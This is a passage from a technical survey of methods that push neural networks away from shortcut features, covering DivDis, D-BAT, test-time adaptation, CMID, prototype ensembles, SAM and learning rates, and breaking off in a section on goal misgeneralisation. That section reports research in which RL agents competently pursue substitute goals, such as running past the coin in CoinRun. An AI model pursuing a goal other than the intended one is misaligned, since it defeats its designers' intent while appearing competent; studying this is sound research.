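Training for disagreement can also test whether a change in the data threatens a deployed model. A second model, called a critic, is trained to fit the training labels and contradict the first model on new, unlabelled data. If the critic can contradict the first model more often on the new data than on data like the training set, the training labels do not determine the answers for the new data. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a flaw in the loss used by an earlier version of this test. With more than two classes, that loss is lowest when the critic spreads its probability evenly over all the classes that the first model did not choose. For an input that is also fairly common in the training data, a critic with five classes might then give 35% to the first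 model's answer and about 16% to each alternative, which still counts as agreement because the first model's answer remains the most probable.

Their replacement is $-\log(1-p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the critic's probability for the first model's answer, so it does not reward an even spread over the alternatives. D-BAT's loss takes the same form when the first network is completely certain. Marchant and colleagues tested the replacement on heart-disease records with five levels of severity, using decision trees instead of neural networks. The replacement raised the AUC for detecting a harmful shift from 0.821 to 0.908 with ten new records, and from 0.995 to 1.000 with fifty.

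## Why diversity needs outside information

DivDis and D-BAT can produce one predictor that uses the animal and another that uses the background, but neither method can determine which predictor people want. The same is true of every method described so far if it has only the training data. The Biased Activity Recognition (BAR) dataset illustrates why.

Its training photographs show actions only in their typical places, such as climbing on rock, so they could serve equally well as training data for the place-recognition task that Teney and colleagues mention. The argument has four steps.

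1. The action and the place each determine the label of every training photograph.
2. The training set would therefore be the same if the task were to recognise places. Only the names of the six classes would differ, and an ordinary classifier does not use the names.
3. A training method computes its result from the training set, so it produces the same predictor for both tasks.
4. When a new photograph combines one action with the usual place of another, the two tasks require different answers, and a predictor can give only one.

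Let $a$ be a predictor's accuracy on such photographs if the task is to recognise actions, and $b$ its accuracy if the task is to recognise places. Step 4 implies

$$a+b\le 1,$$

so a method that scores 90% on actions would score at most 10% on places. A penalty that moves a network from the simple feature to the complex one helps with one task and harms the other.

A collection of predictors avoids this trade-off as long as it contains both rules, which is why Teney and colleagues prefer it to a single penalty. But someone still has to choose a predictor from the collection, and the training set doesn't provide enough information to do so. Unlabelled photographs of people climbing on ice don't either, because they would be the same for both tasks. They can help a method separate the two features, but not identify which one matters.

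*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports underspecification in every application it examined, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Models from the same training pipeline performed similarly on ordinary tests but differently under stress tests.

### Exceptions and pretraining

The first step rarely holds exactly in natural data. For example, the Waterbirds training set contains a few waterbirds on land, which favour the bird over the background. But a network can memorise these images because there are so few, and a person may not know whether such exceptions are informative or mislabelled. Exceptions can even favour the shortcut, as in Colored MNIST.

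The third step leaves out everything a method uses besides the training set, such as the network's architecture and starting weights. A network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned from over a million photographs that people labelled by the object they show. The limit on $a+b$ still applies, but pretraining can make the network more likely to use objects than backgrounds, which is usually what people want.

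Benoit and colleagues measured the effect of pretraining on a version of Waterbirds with no exceptions to the correlation between bird type and background. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights had a worst-group accuracy of 25.0% with DivDis and 15.0% with D-BAT. Starting from ImageNet weights raised these to 70.5% and 67.7%. Pretraining also improved standard training, from 8.6% to 30.1%, so neither pretraining nor diversification would have been enough alone.

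### How much diversification achieves by itself

Benoit and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why making hypotheses different is not enough on its own. A flexible network can fit the training labels and still give any combination of answers on new data. For 20 new images and two classes, there are $2^{20}$ combinations (about a million), so a few hypotheses cover almost none of them, however different they are.

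They prove that even a large and diverse set can miss the right answers completely. Suppose that four new images all belong to class 0, so the correct answers are 0000. Consider seven hypotheses that answer

$$0011,\ 0101,\ 0110,\ 1001,\ 1010,\ 1100,\ 1111.$$

Any two of these hypotheses disagree on at least two of the four images, yet none gets more than two right. The general construction gives $2N-1$ such hypotheses for $N$ images, for example when $N$ is a power of two. So when two hypotheses are enough in practice, something other than the diversity term must be leading them to useful rules.

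Part of the explanation is that networks do not learn arbitrary combinations of answers. To test this, Benoit and colleagues trained two new networks on the labels that a hypothesis assigns and measured how often the two agreed on further images. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, they agreed 81% of the time for DivDis and 82% for D-BAT, close to the 83% for the true labels and well above the 63% for random ones. Both methods had therefore found regular rules that networks can easily learn. But the hypotheses were only 57.3% and 60.1% accurate, so most of these rules were not the ones people had in mind.

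### Four findings about DivDis and D-BAT

Most of Benoit and colleagues' experiments use an oracle to pick the best hypothesis, so poor results mean that no good hypothesis was available, not that the wrong one was picked.

The first finding is that each method's accuracy depends on how often the two features agree in the unlabelled data. On images that stack a digit and a photograph, D-BAT did best when the features never agreed and DivDis did best when they agreed half the time, as the theory predicts. Away from its best setting, a method lost up to 30 percentage points. Retuning the weight of the diversity term for each setting did not make up the loss, even though the tuning used labelled images without the shortcut. The effect was much smaller when the task was to predict hair colour in CelebA, with gender as a perfect shortcut. When the rate of agreement rose from 0 to one half, D-BAT's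 average accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.8%, and that of a sequential version of DivDis rose from 84.8% to 86.1%. Both fell to about 74% when the features always agreed.

The second finding is that the choice of network matters at least as much. Benoit and colleagues compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining on Office-Home and on Waterbirds without exceptions. The table shows average accuracy for Office-Home and worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds. The vision transformers (ViT) differ in how they were pretrained on ImageNet.

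| Network | Office-Home: standard / D-BAT / DivDis | Waterbirds: standard / D-BAT / DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random start | 10.4 / 9.5 / 7.0% | 8.6 / 15.0 / 25.0% |
| ResNet-50, labels | 58.3 / 58.2 / 55.9% | 30.1 / 67.7 / 70.5% |
| ViT, labels | 75.9 / 79.2 / 70.7% | 33.1 / 57.2 / 22.7% |
| ViT, reconstruction of hidden patches | 61.2 / 61.9 / 47.9% | 11.9 / 55.5 / 38.9% |
| ViT, self-supervised (DINO) | 55.5 / 61.6 / 10.3% | 9.2 / 47.6 / 11.2% |

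No network was best on both datasets. Using the second-best network instead of the best reduced performance by 10 to 21 points, depending on the method and dataset. ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide, since the transformer with the highest ImageNet score was the one pretrained to reconstruct hidden patches. On Office-Home, replacing the ResNet with the best transformer improved standard training by 17.6 points. Adding D-BAT to that transformer improved performance by another 3.3 points, while adding DivDis instead reduced it by 5.2.

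Third, the best network depends on the unlabelled data. To show this for D-BAT, Benoit and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, which served as the true labels. They then found two other labellings of the images, one that a simple fully connected network learns more readily than the true labels and one that a ResNet-18 learns more readily. They trained only on images for which all three labellings agree, so each network first learned the labelling that was easier for it.

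Benoit and colleagues used the same training images in two tests but changed the unlabelled images. In the first test, the true labels of the unlabelled images always contradicted the fully connected network's shortcut and were unrelated to the ResNet's. The fully connected network reached 89.2% and the ResNet 56.7%. In the second test, the roles were reversed, and the fully connected network reached 55.4% and the ResNet 77.0%. The data were designed to produce this reversal, so the result shows that a network chosen for one set of unlabelled data can fail completely on another, but not how often this happens in practice.

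Fourth, more hypotheses did not help. On Waterbirds, D-BAT's second predictor with the labelled ViT scored 57.2%, and the third, fourth and fifth scored about 45%. For each method and dataset, going from two to five hypotheses with the second-best network never closed the gap to the best network. DivDis got worse with up to 64 heads. Benoit and colleagues suspect that its loss, an average over all pairs of heads, becomes hard to minimise beyond about eight heads. This would be a flaw in the training procedure, not a general limit. Larger collections did help somewhat with the gradient penalty on the four-block collages.

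### Choosing a model without the test labels

Neither the training set nor held-out data from the same distribution can show which features a network should use. A validation set from a shifted distribution is more informative, but only if its shift affects the same features as the shift in deployment. With the feature sieve, the selected network used either the digit or the photograph, depending on the validation data.

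A few labels from the target data are a more direct way to choose a hypothesis, and very few were enough for the two heads of DivDis. With 64 hypotheses and two classes, each label can at best rule out half of the remaining candidates, so at least six labels are necessary. In practice it takes more, because real hypotheses make mistakes and usually mix features. Labels don't help if the collection contains no good hypothesis, which Benoit and colleagues found is common with the wrong network.

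A person who knows which feature should matter can instead inspect maps of the image regions that influence a model's predictions, like those for DivDis. This is easiest when the features occupy separate parts of the image. A map would help much less in distinguishing an object's shape from its colour, because both are in the same place.

### Adapting several copies to unlabelled test data

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model to new data as they arrive, without any labels. It commonly makes the model's predictions more confident by minimising their entropy, which for a two-class prediction with probability $p$ is

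$$H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

Since $H(p)=H(1-p)$, a model that is 99% sure of "waterbird" has the same entropy as one that is 99% sure of "landbird". Low entropy means only that the model is confident. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran an existing method, DeYO, five times on blurred ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. The final entropies were nearly identical, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy scored only 34.6%, so entropy would have been a poor way to choose among them.

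Their remedy is to adapt several copies at once and average their predictions, so nobody has to choose. The copies share most of the network and differ only in the parameters of its normalisation layers, which rescale the activity inside it. Each of the $K$ copies has its own parameters $\theta_i$ and its own optimiser settings. Training on a batch $X$ of test images minimises

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ell(X;\theta_i)+\frac{\lambda}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\left\langle\nabla_X\ell(X;\theta_i),\nabla_X\ell(X;\theta_j)\right\rangle,$$

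where $\ell$ is the entropy loss. The second term penalises copies whose losses respond to the input in the same way, much like the earlier penalties on classifiers' input gradients. (The paper prints this term with a minus sign, which would reward similar gradients, but its description makes clear that the aim is to penalise them.) Two alternatives push apart the copies' predictions or their parameters. Three copies were enough for most of the benefit, at roughly three times the computation of a single model.

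Shamsi and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, and on two datasets with shortcuts. They also tried three copies without a diversity term, which shows how much of the improvement comes from averaging alone.

| Average accuracy | DeYO | Three copies | Three copies with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one image at a time (ViT) | 60.6% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
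| ImageNet, mixed corruptions (ViT) | 57.1% | 60.6% | 61.4% |
| ImageNet, mixed corruptions (ResNet-50) | 31.4% | 33.1% | 34.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (CLIP) | 59.6% | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| Colored MNIST | 76.9% | 79.2% | 81.3% |
| Waterbirds | 86.5% | 87.9% | 89.2% |

The full method beat DeYO in every comparison, but at least half of each gain came from using three copies, and on CIFAR-10 almost all of it did. The gradient penalty helped more when class proportions shifted during testing. With a ResNet-50, it raised accuracy to 43.3%, compared with 41.7% for both DeYO and the copies without the penalty. On mixed corruptions with the ResNet-50, SAR, an older single-model method, beat all of these, with 38.1% accuracy. The Waterbirds figures are averages over all images, so they do not show how the method affected the worst group.

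The largest difference on Colored MNIST was between DeYO and the older methods. SAR scored 57.3%, almost 20 points less than DeYO. DeYO adapts only on images where shuffling patches greatly lowers the model's confidence in its answer. Shuffling destroys a digit's shape but leaves its colour, so this rule excludes images that the model classifies by colour. The two methods differ in other ways, but much of the gap probably comes from DeYO's assumption that shape matters. That assumption is outside information that the designers supplied, and it seems to have helped far more than the diversity penalty.

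### Training environments that differ

Training data from several environments, such as hospitals or cameras, can also help to identify the intended feature. This requires the assumption that the core feature's relation to the label is the same everywhere, while the shortcut's relation varies. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study when this is enough. In a simple version of their model, the label $Y$ depends on the core feature $c$, and the shortcut $s$ depends on the label with a strength $\mu_e$ that can differ between environments:

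$$Y=c+\varepsilon,\qquad s=\mu_e Y+\eta.$$

If $c$, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent with variance 1, the best linear prediction of $Y$ from $c$ has a slope of 1 in every environment. The slope for $s$ is $2\mu_e/(2\mu_e^2+1)$. If $\mu_e$ is 1 in one environment and 2 in another, this slope differs between them ($2/3$ and $4/9$), which reveals the shortcut. If $\mu_e$ is 1 in both, the slope is $2/3$ in both, and the shortcut looks as stable as the core feature. Zhou and colleagues prove that in their model no amount of data is then enough to identify the core features. Dividing BAR's training photographs into environments would fail for the same reason, because the place would determine the label in every environment.

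How much the environments differ therefore matters more than how many there are. If $k$ of the $d$ input dimensions carry the core features, the number of examples needed from each of $E$ environments is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2},$$

where $\gamma$ measures how far the shortcuts shift between environments. Halving the shift quadruples the number of examples. The formula assumes Gaussian data and environments that vary along every shortcut direction. The simplest guarantee of this kind needs at least one more environment than there are such directions, although fewer can be enough if the shortcuts have additional structure.

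In synthetic data, one method correctly selected 20% of the core features when $\gamma$ was 0.1 and 100% when it was 0.6. The results on images are harder to interpret because Zhou and colleagues created the high-diversity setting by removing the bias that the environments shared, which makes the task easier for any method. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO rose from 79% in the low-diversity setting to 87% in the high-diversity one. Standard training, which ignores environments, improved more, from 68% to 84%, so the advantage of group DRO shrank from 11 points to 3.

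They suggest checking how much each learned feature's correlation with the label varies between environments. If it varies little, collecting data from different environments should help more than collecting more data from similar ones.

Even when the environments differ enough, finding the core features may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems that an exhaustive search can solve with a moderate amount of data. They show that any fast algorithm for these problems could also find a few relevant inputs hidden among many irrelevant ones, a task they assume to be computationally hard. The assumption is unproven, and the result covers only the worst case. In a separate synthetic experiment with 20 features, 4 of them core, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. It had only 4,845 sets of four features to check, but with 1,000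 features it would have about 41 billion.

Fast methods can succeed when the problem has helpful structure, such as when each shortcut's correlation with the label visibly changes between environments. Zhou and colleagues think Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds roughly meet this condition, so computational hardness is unlikely to explain failures on those datasets.

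## Making the output layer, the optimizer and the data give weight to more features

A standard network often contains the complex feature, but its last layer gives it little weight. The feature sieve's decoding tests suggest this, and so do results from retraining the last layer. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) lists results for Waterbirds in which a standard network had a worst-group accuracy of 69.1%. Retraining only its last layer on balanced validation images raised this to 89.0%. The earlier layers had not changed, so they must already have contained enough information about the bird.

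In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) argue that networks neglect some features because they make fewer copies of them. They trained a small network to distinguish the digits 1 and 5 in images where colour also predicted the digit, but less reliably than shape. Of the 32 units in the last hidden layer, 26 closely tracked colour and only four closely tracked shape. The network's accuracy was 59.1% on test images with random colours.

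Copies matter because gradient descent tends towards a maximum-margin classifier, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Spreading a total weight of $w$ evenly over $d$ copies of a feature adds only $w^2/d$ to that sum, so the classifier favors features with many copies. If two features are equally informative and the last hidden layer holds $d$ copies of one and a single copy of the other, the maximum-margin classifier gives all $d+1$ units the same weight, so the copied feature has $d$ times as much influence.

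### Rebuilding the hidden layer from the logits

Addepalli and colleagues add a penalty, the feature reconstruction regulariser, when the logits carry too little information to rebuild the last hidden layer. If $h$ is that layer's activity, $W$ the weights of the output layer and $T$ a second mapping that learns to reverse the first, the penalty is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{FRR}}=\left\lVert h-T(W^\top h)\right\rVert_p.$$

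In the example with $d$ copies, minimising this penalty provably gives both features the same total weight. The proof uses $p=\infty$, which counts only the unit with the largest error, so extra copies make no difference. Some experiments use $p=1$, which adds up the errors and so counts every copy.

The penalty can't preserve all the information in a thousand units, since there are only ten logits. It also depends on differences between images of the same class. If the class completely determined every unit's activity, a classifier that used only the digit in a stacked image could also rebuild the activity of the units for the photograph, because the digit reveals the class.

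The method starts from a network trained in the standard way. It first freezes everything except the output layer and retrains that layer with the penalty. It then freezes the output layer and fine-tunes the rest of the network with the same penalty. If both parts were trained together, the network could keep the penalty low by filling its last hidden layer with copies of one simple feature, because copies are easy to reconstruct.

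Addepalli and colleagues tested this on a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, with one ResNet-18 for the digit and another for the photograph. They measured how well the classifier could use the photograph by replacing the digit network's features with their average over all images.

| Accuracy from the photograph (Addepalli and colleagues) | |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 51.9% |
| Output layer retrained without the penalty | 52.7% |
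| Output layer retrained with the penalty | 59.1% |
| Remaining layers then fine-tuned with the penalty | 68.1% |
| Standard features, output layer retrained with random digits | 65.1% |
| Fine-tuned features, output layer retrained with random digits | 77.4% |
| Whole network trained with random digits | 88.5% |

The classifier made more use of the photograph, and the features themselves improved, from 65.1% to 77.4%. But this test is milder than randomising the digits, because an average digit gives no misleading evidence. The final network still scored 99.5% from the digit alone, and it might well rely on the digit when the two conflict. Using separate networks also made the task easier, because features of the digit could not displace features of the photograph in shared layers. Even standard training reached 51.9% here, compared with 10% for guessing, whereas the single networks of Shah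 and colleagues did not use the photograph.

On DomainBed, a group of image benchmarks whose test images come from an unseen source, the method raised average accuracy over five datasets from 63.3% to 66.8%. Addepalli and colleagues chose its settings using only data from the training sources, so the gain didn't require knowing how the test images would differ. Accuracy rose by 8.0 points on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, but by only 0.1 points on the VLCS dataset.

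### Penalising dependence on a simple model

Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, use a deliberately weak model to capture the shortcut. Their method, CMID, first trains a simple model $M_s$ on the task. It then trains the main model $M$ to minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(M(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\,I(M;M_s\mid Y).$$

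The second term is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much one model's prediction reveals about the other's when the label is known.

Without conditioning on the label, the penalty would discourage accuracy. Suppose that two classes are equally common and both models are right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. They agree on 82% of the examples, so their mutual information is about 0.32 bits. To reduce this to zero, the main model would have to agree with the simple one only half the time, which would limit its accuracy to at most 60%. But the two predictions are independent given the label, so the conditional mutual information is zero and the main model incurs no penalty. The conditional version penalises a main model that tends to make the same mistakes as the simple one. DivDis can use unconditional mutual information because it is computed on target images,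 where the shortcut need not be correlated with the label.

If the simple model is always right, the label determines its prediction, so the conditional mutual information is zero whatever the main model predicts. In practice, CMID estimates this quantity from predicted probabilities, which still vary between examples of the same class. This may be why CMID made a network use both features in synthetic data where either feature alone predicted the label perfectly.

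The simple model has to be strong enough to learn the shortcut but too weak to learn much else. On clean test data, a linear model identified the colours of Colored MNIST perfectly and the digits with 86.6% accuracy. A shallow convolutional network classified the backgrounds of Waterbirds with 78.4% accuracy and the birds with 60.4%. This network worked best of the four simple models that Vasudeva and colleagues compared for Waterbirds. The linear model could not recognise the backgrounds well enough, while two ResNets also learned about the birds.

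They also prove a guarantee for linear predictors with $d$ core features and one shortcut, all with Gaussian noise, when the simple model uses only the shortcut. Limiting the conditional mutual information to $\frac12\log(1+c^2)$ ensures that

$$|w_s|\,\sigma_s\le c\sqrt d\,|w_c|\,\sigma_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are the weights on the shortcut and on each core feature, and $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_c$ are the standard deviations of their noise. A stricter limit means a smaller $c$, and the shortcut's weight goes to zero with it.

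CMID can handle more than one shortcut. Color+Patch MNIST adds a small patch to Colored MNIST, and the patch's position also predicts the label in training. When both correlations were reversed at test time, CMID scored 59.4%, compared with 14.0% for standard training and 14.1% for group DRO. CMID scored almost the same on ordinary test data (60.3%), which suggests that it relied little on either shortcut. Both of its scores were still below the 75% that a perfect shape classifier would reach.

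Results on natural data were mixed. On tumour images from a new hospital in Camelyon17, CMID scored 77.9%, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points, while standard training scored 66.5%. Just Train Twice, an earlier method that gives more weight to examples a first network misclassified, scored 78.0%. CMID raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 84.3% on Waterbirds and from 57.4% to 74.8% on CivilComments, a test of toxic-comment detection across demographic groups, but average accuracy fell by more than eight points on both. Vasudeva and colleagues did not use group labels in training, but they used them in the validation data to select models.

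CMID raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.2% to 75.3%, still below the 81.1% of Just Train Twice. A small network recognised gender, the shortcut, with 88.3% accuracy and hair colour, the core feature, with 84.3%, so the shortcut was hardly simpler. CMID helps less in such a case because its simple model learns both features.

### Several prototypes on fixed features

Diverse Prototypical Ensembles, the method of To and colleagues, leaves a trained network unchanged and replaces its last layer with 15 small classifiers. Each classifier learns one prototype per class, a point in the network's feature space, and favours the class whose prototype is nearest:

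$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(-D(f(x),p^{(y)})\right)}{\sum_k\exp\left(-D(f(x),p^{(k)})\right)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's feature vector, $p^{(k)}$ is the prototype for class $k$, and $D$ is a scaled distance between the two vectors after each has been given length 1. The classifiers train one after another, each on a different random sample of the validation data, and the method averages their predictions. When the $n$-th classifier trains, a penalty pushes its prototypes away from the directions of the earlier ones:

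$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{IPS}}=\sum_k\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{\left|\langle p_i^{(k)},p_j^{(k)}\rangle\right|}{n\,d},$$

where $i$ and $j$ run over the classifiers trained so far and $d$ is the number of feature dimensions.

Perpendicular prototypes can still rely on the same feature, as can models with orthogonal gradients. When To and colleagues had ChatGPT describe the Waterbirds images closest to each prototype, it found themes such as habitat and pose. Some prototypes therefore seem to have captured the background, which is the shortcut in this dataset.

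To and colleagues chose the method's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. When group labels are available, they also recommend training each classifier on a sample with equal numbers from every group, and otherwise they balance only the classes. Even then, the Waterbirds validation data can help, because Sagawa and colleagues built it so that each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water.

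| Worst-group accuracy (To and colleagues) | Standard training | Last layer retrained | Prototypes, classes balanced | Prototypes, groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 73.7% | 81.9% | 87.7% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 64.4% | 69.9% | 71.5% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 63.8% | 69.3% | 74.8% |

The retrained last layers in this table used class-balanced data. On Waterbirds, that step accounts for most of the improvement, while on CelebA and the two text datasets the prototypes add more. Diversity explains only part of what they add. On average over four datasets, 15 prototypes per class improved worst-group accuracy by a relative 3.7% over a single one, and using up to 40 gave no further gain. The penalty helped, since ensembles trained with it beat those that differed only in their random samples. Its strength mattered little on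 Waterbirds, so tuning on group labels may not have been necessary there.

### An optimiser that looks one step uphill

The choice of optimiser can also affect which features a network learns. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the weights $w$ a small distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss $L$ fastest. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

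$$\tilde w=w+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert},\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(\tilde w).$$

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) was designed to find flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely increase it. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) argue that SAM also makes networks learn features more evenly.

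Suppose that the logit for an example with label $+1$ is $v_e\phi_e+v_h\phi_h$, and that the network has learned the easy feature well ($\phi_e=3$) and the hard one poorly ($\phi_h=0.5$). If both output weights are 1, the logit is 3.5 and the slope of the loss is 0.03. The direction that raises the loss fastest mostly reduces the weight on the easy feature. After an exaggerated step of $\rho=0.5$ in that direction, the weights are $v_e=0.51$ and $v_h=0.92$, the logit falls to about 2, and the slope rises to 0.12.

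The example now counts about four times as much in the update, which partly undoes gradient starvation. The signal for improving each feature is also proportional to its output weight, so the hard feature gets a larger share of the update. Springer and colleagues applied these two effects separately in a synthetic task with one linear and one spiral-shaped feature. Each improved the spiral feature by a similar amount, and together they matched the improvement from a version of SAM that perturbs only the last layer's weights.

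On image datasets, linear classifiers, or probes, were trained to recover each feature from a network's last hidden layer. The probes' training data were images in which the two features were unrelated.

| Probing error (Springer and colleagues) | Standard optimiser | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, hair colour (core) | 10.9% | 8.7% |
| CelebA, gender (shortcut) | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds, bird (core) | 11.7% | 7.8% |
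| Waterbirds, background (shortcut) | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, photograph | 12.7% | 10.2% |

SAM made both features, including the shortcut, easier to recover. This helps anyone who will retrain the last layer on balanced data, but how easily a feature can be recovered does not measure how much the original classifier relied on it.

### Large learning rates

Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, is even simpler. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks with a range of learning rates, up to the point where training broke down. For several architectures, higher learning rates improved accuracy on test data without the shortcut, both on synthetic data and on altered or combined images. They also improved a pretrained transformer's worst-group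 accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds. The paper's main figures rescale each measure to its own range, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size.

The proposed mechanism starts early in training, when the network has learned only the shortcut. Large steps make the weights and logits grow quickly, and the network becomes very confident, including on examples where the shortcut is wrong. Suppose the shortcut is wrong on one example in ten, and the margin is −1 on that example and 1 on the other nine. The exception then supplies 23% of the total slope of the loss. Multiplying every logit by five raises its share to 94%, so each update mainly pushes the network away from the shortcut. With small steps, the exceptions never dominate, and the network can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

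Spectral decoupling does the reverse by holding the logits down, but both methods need exceptions to learn from. Exceptions made up between 2.5% and 10% of the synthetic and combined datasets of Barsbey and colleagues. Across networks, the peak share of the training loss that came from exceptions correlated strongly with accuracy on unbiased test data. This fits the mechanism but does not prove that the larger share caused the higher accuracy.

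Barsbey and colleagues also compared the learning rate with weight penalties, batch size, momentum, a loss that emphasises difficult examples, and an adaptive form of SAM. Large learning rates did as well as or better than the alternatives on robustness, use of the core feature and how far the network could be shrunk afterwards. Adding a weight penalty sometimes improved the results further. On ordinary CIFAR images, networks trained with large learning rates were more accurate and relied less on backgrounds, so part of the known benefit of large learning rates may come from avoiding shortcuts nobody has labelled. They leave the effect of several shortcuts at once to future work.

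### Repeating hard examples in language models

SAM is slow and memory-intensive for language models. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization in LLMs*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a version of SAM for language models took over six times as long as the common optimiser AdamW to fine-tune a 2.7-billion-parameter model, and used about twice the memory. They therefore tried to get a similar effect by changing the training data.

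Their theory concerns a simplified transformer that learns one feature after another, from the strongest to the weakest. If $v_i$ is the weight on a feature of strength $\lambda_i$, its early growth under gradient descent and under SAM follows

$$\tau\dot v_i=\lambda_i^2v_i^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tau\dot v_i=\lambda_i^2v_i^2-\frac{2\rho}{\sqrt3}\lambda_i^2v_i,$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. SAM slows the learning of every feature, but it slows the strong ones proportionally more, so the learning times become more even. Gangavarapu and colleagues prove this for a small enough $\rho$ and use the evenness of the times as their measure of simplicity bias.

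To even out learning without SAM, one method repeats the training examples that a model learns late. It first trains a small proxy model, Pythia-70M, for a third of a pass through the data and records each example's loss at five checkpoints. It then clusters the examples into two groups by how their losses change, and adds copies of the higher-loss group to the training set. Unlike group DRO, this method needs no group labels.

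The proxy marked about 38% of the examples as hard in MathInstruct, a collection of about 262,000 mathematics problems with solutions. Gangavarapu and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters. Repeating the hard examples improved all four, by up to 18% in relative terms, which would raise an accuracy of 20% to 23.6%. The weakest models gained most, and the method helped with both AdamW and a newer optimiser, Muon.

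The extra training steps do not explain the gains, because repeating the same number of random examples made little difference and repeating easy ones lowered accuracy. Using the 2.7-billion-parameter model as its own proxy gave similar results to using the small model, which had selected 28% fewer examples. New versions of the hard problems, written by a language model, helped less than exact copies, perhaps because only about half of the new versions still counted as hard. Using copies and new versions together worked best.

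These gains are on six mathematics benchmarks, and the reported checkpoint for each model was the one with the highest average score on them. The benchmarks vary in style and difficulty, but none is designed to make a feature that worked in training fail. The results are therefore evidence that the models improved at mathematics, but not that they rely less on shortcuts.

A high loss also doesn't show why an example is hard. The example may contradict a shortcut, require a longer calculation or have a wrong solution, and the clustering doesn't distinguish between these cases. Like other forms of reweighting, repeating examples can weaken a shortcut only if some training examples contradict it.

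## Agents that keep several candidate goals

When a shortcut learned in training fails, a classifier gives wrong answers, but an agent may skilfully pursue the wrong goal, which is potentially more dangerous. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training.

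*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and learns to repeat those that lead to reward. The paper's best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that generates new levels automatically. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, it was at a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

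"Get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in every training level, so the reward alone doesn't determine which one an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn the substitute goal when it depends on simpler features than the intended goal or earns reward more often. A maze with keys and chests illustrates the second case. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

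In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned its target's colour more than its shape.

### How much variety in training is enough

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in as little as 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Even agents trained without any such levels missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so they did not ignore it entirely.

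The required share depends on the task. In a maze where a mouse searches for cheese, the cheese was at first always in the top right corner, and the mouse learned to go there. The researchers then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner. The mouse kept relying on the corner until that region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always there.

One agent can also hold more than one wrong goal. The agents in these experiments were trained with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, although the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall. The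 actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. Correcting only the critic might therefore not correct the agent's behavior.

To separate a wrong goal from mere incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes:

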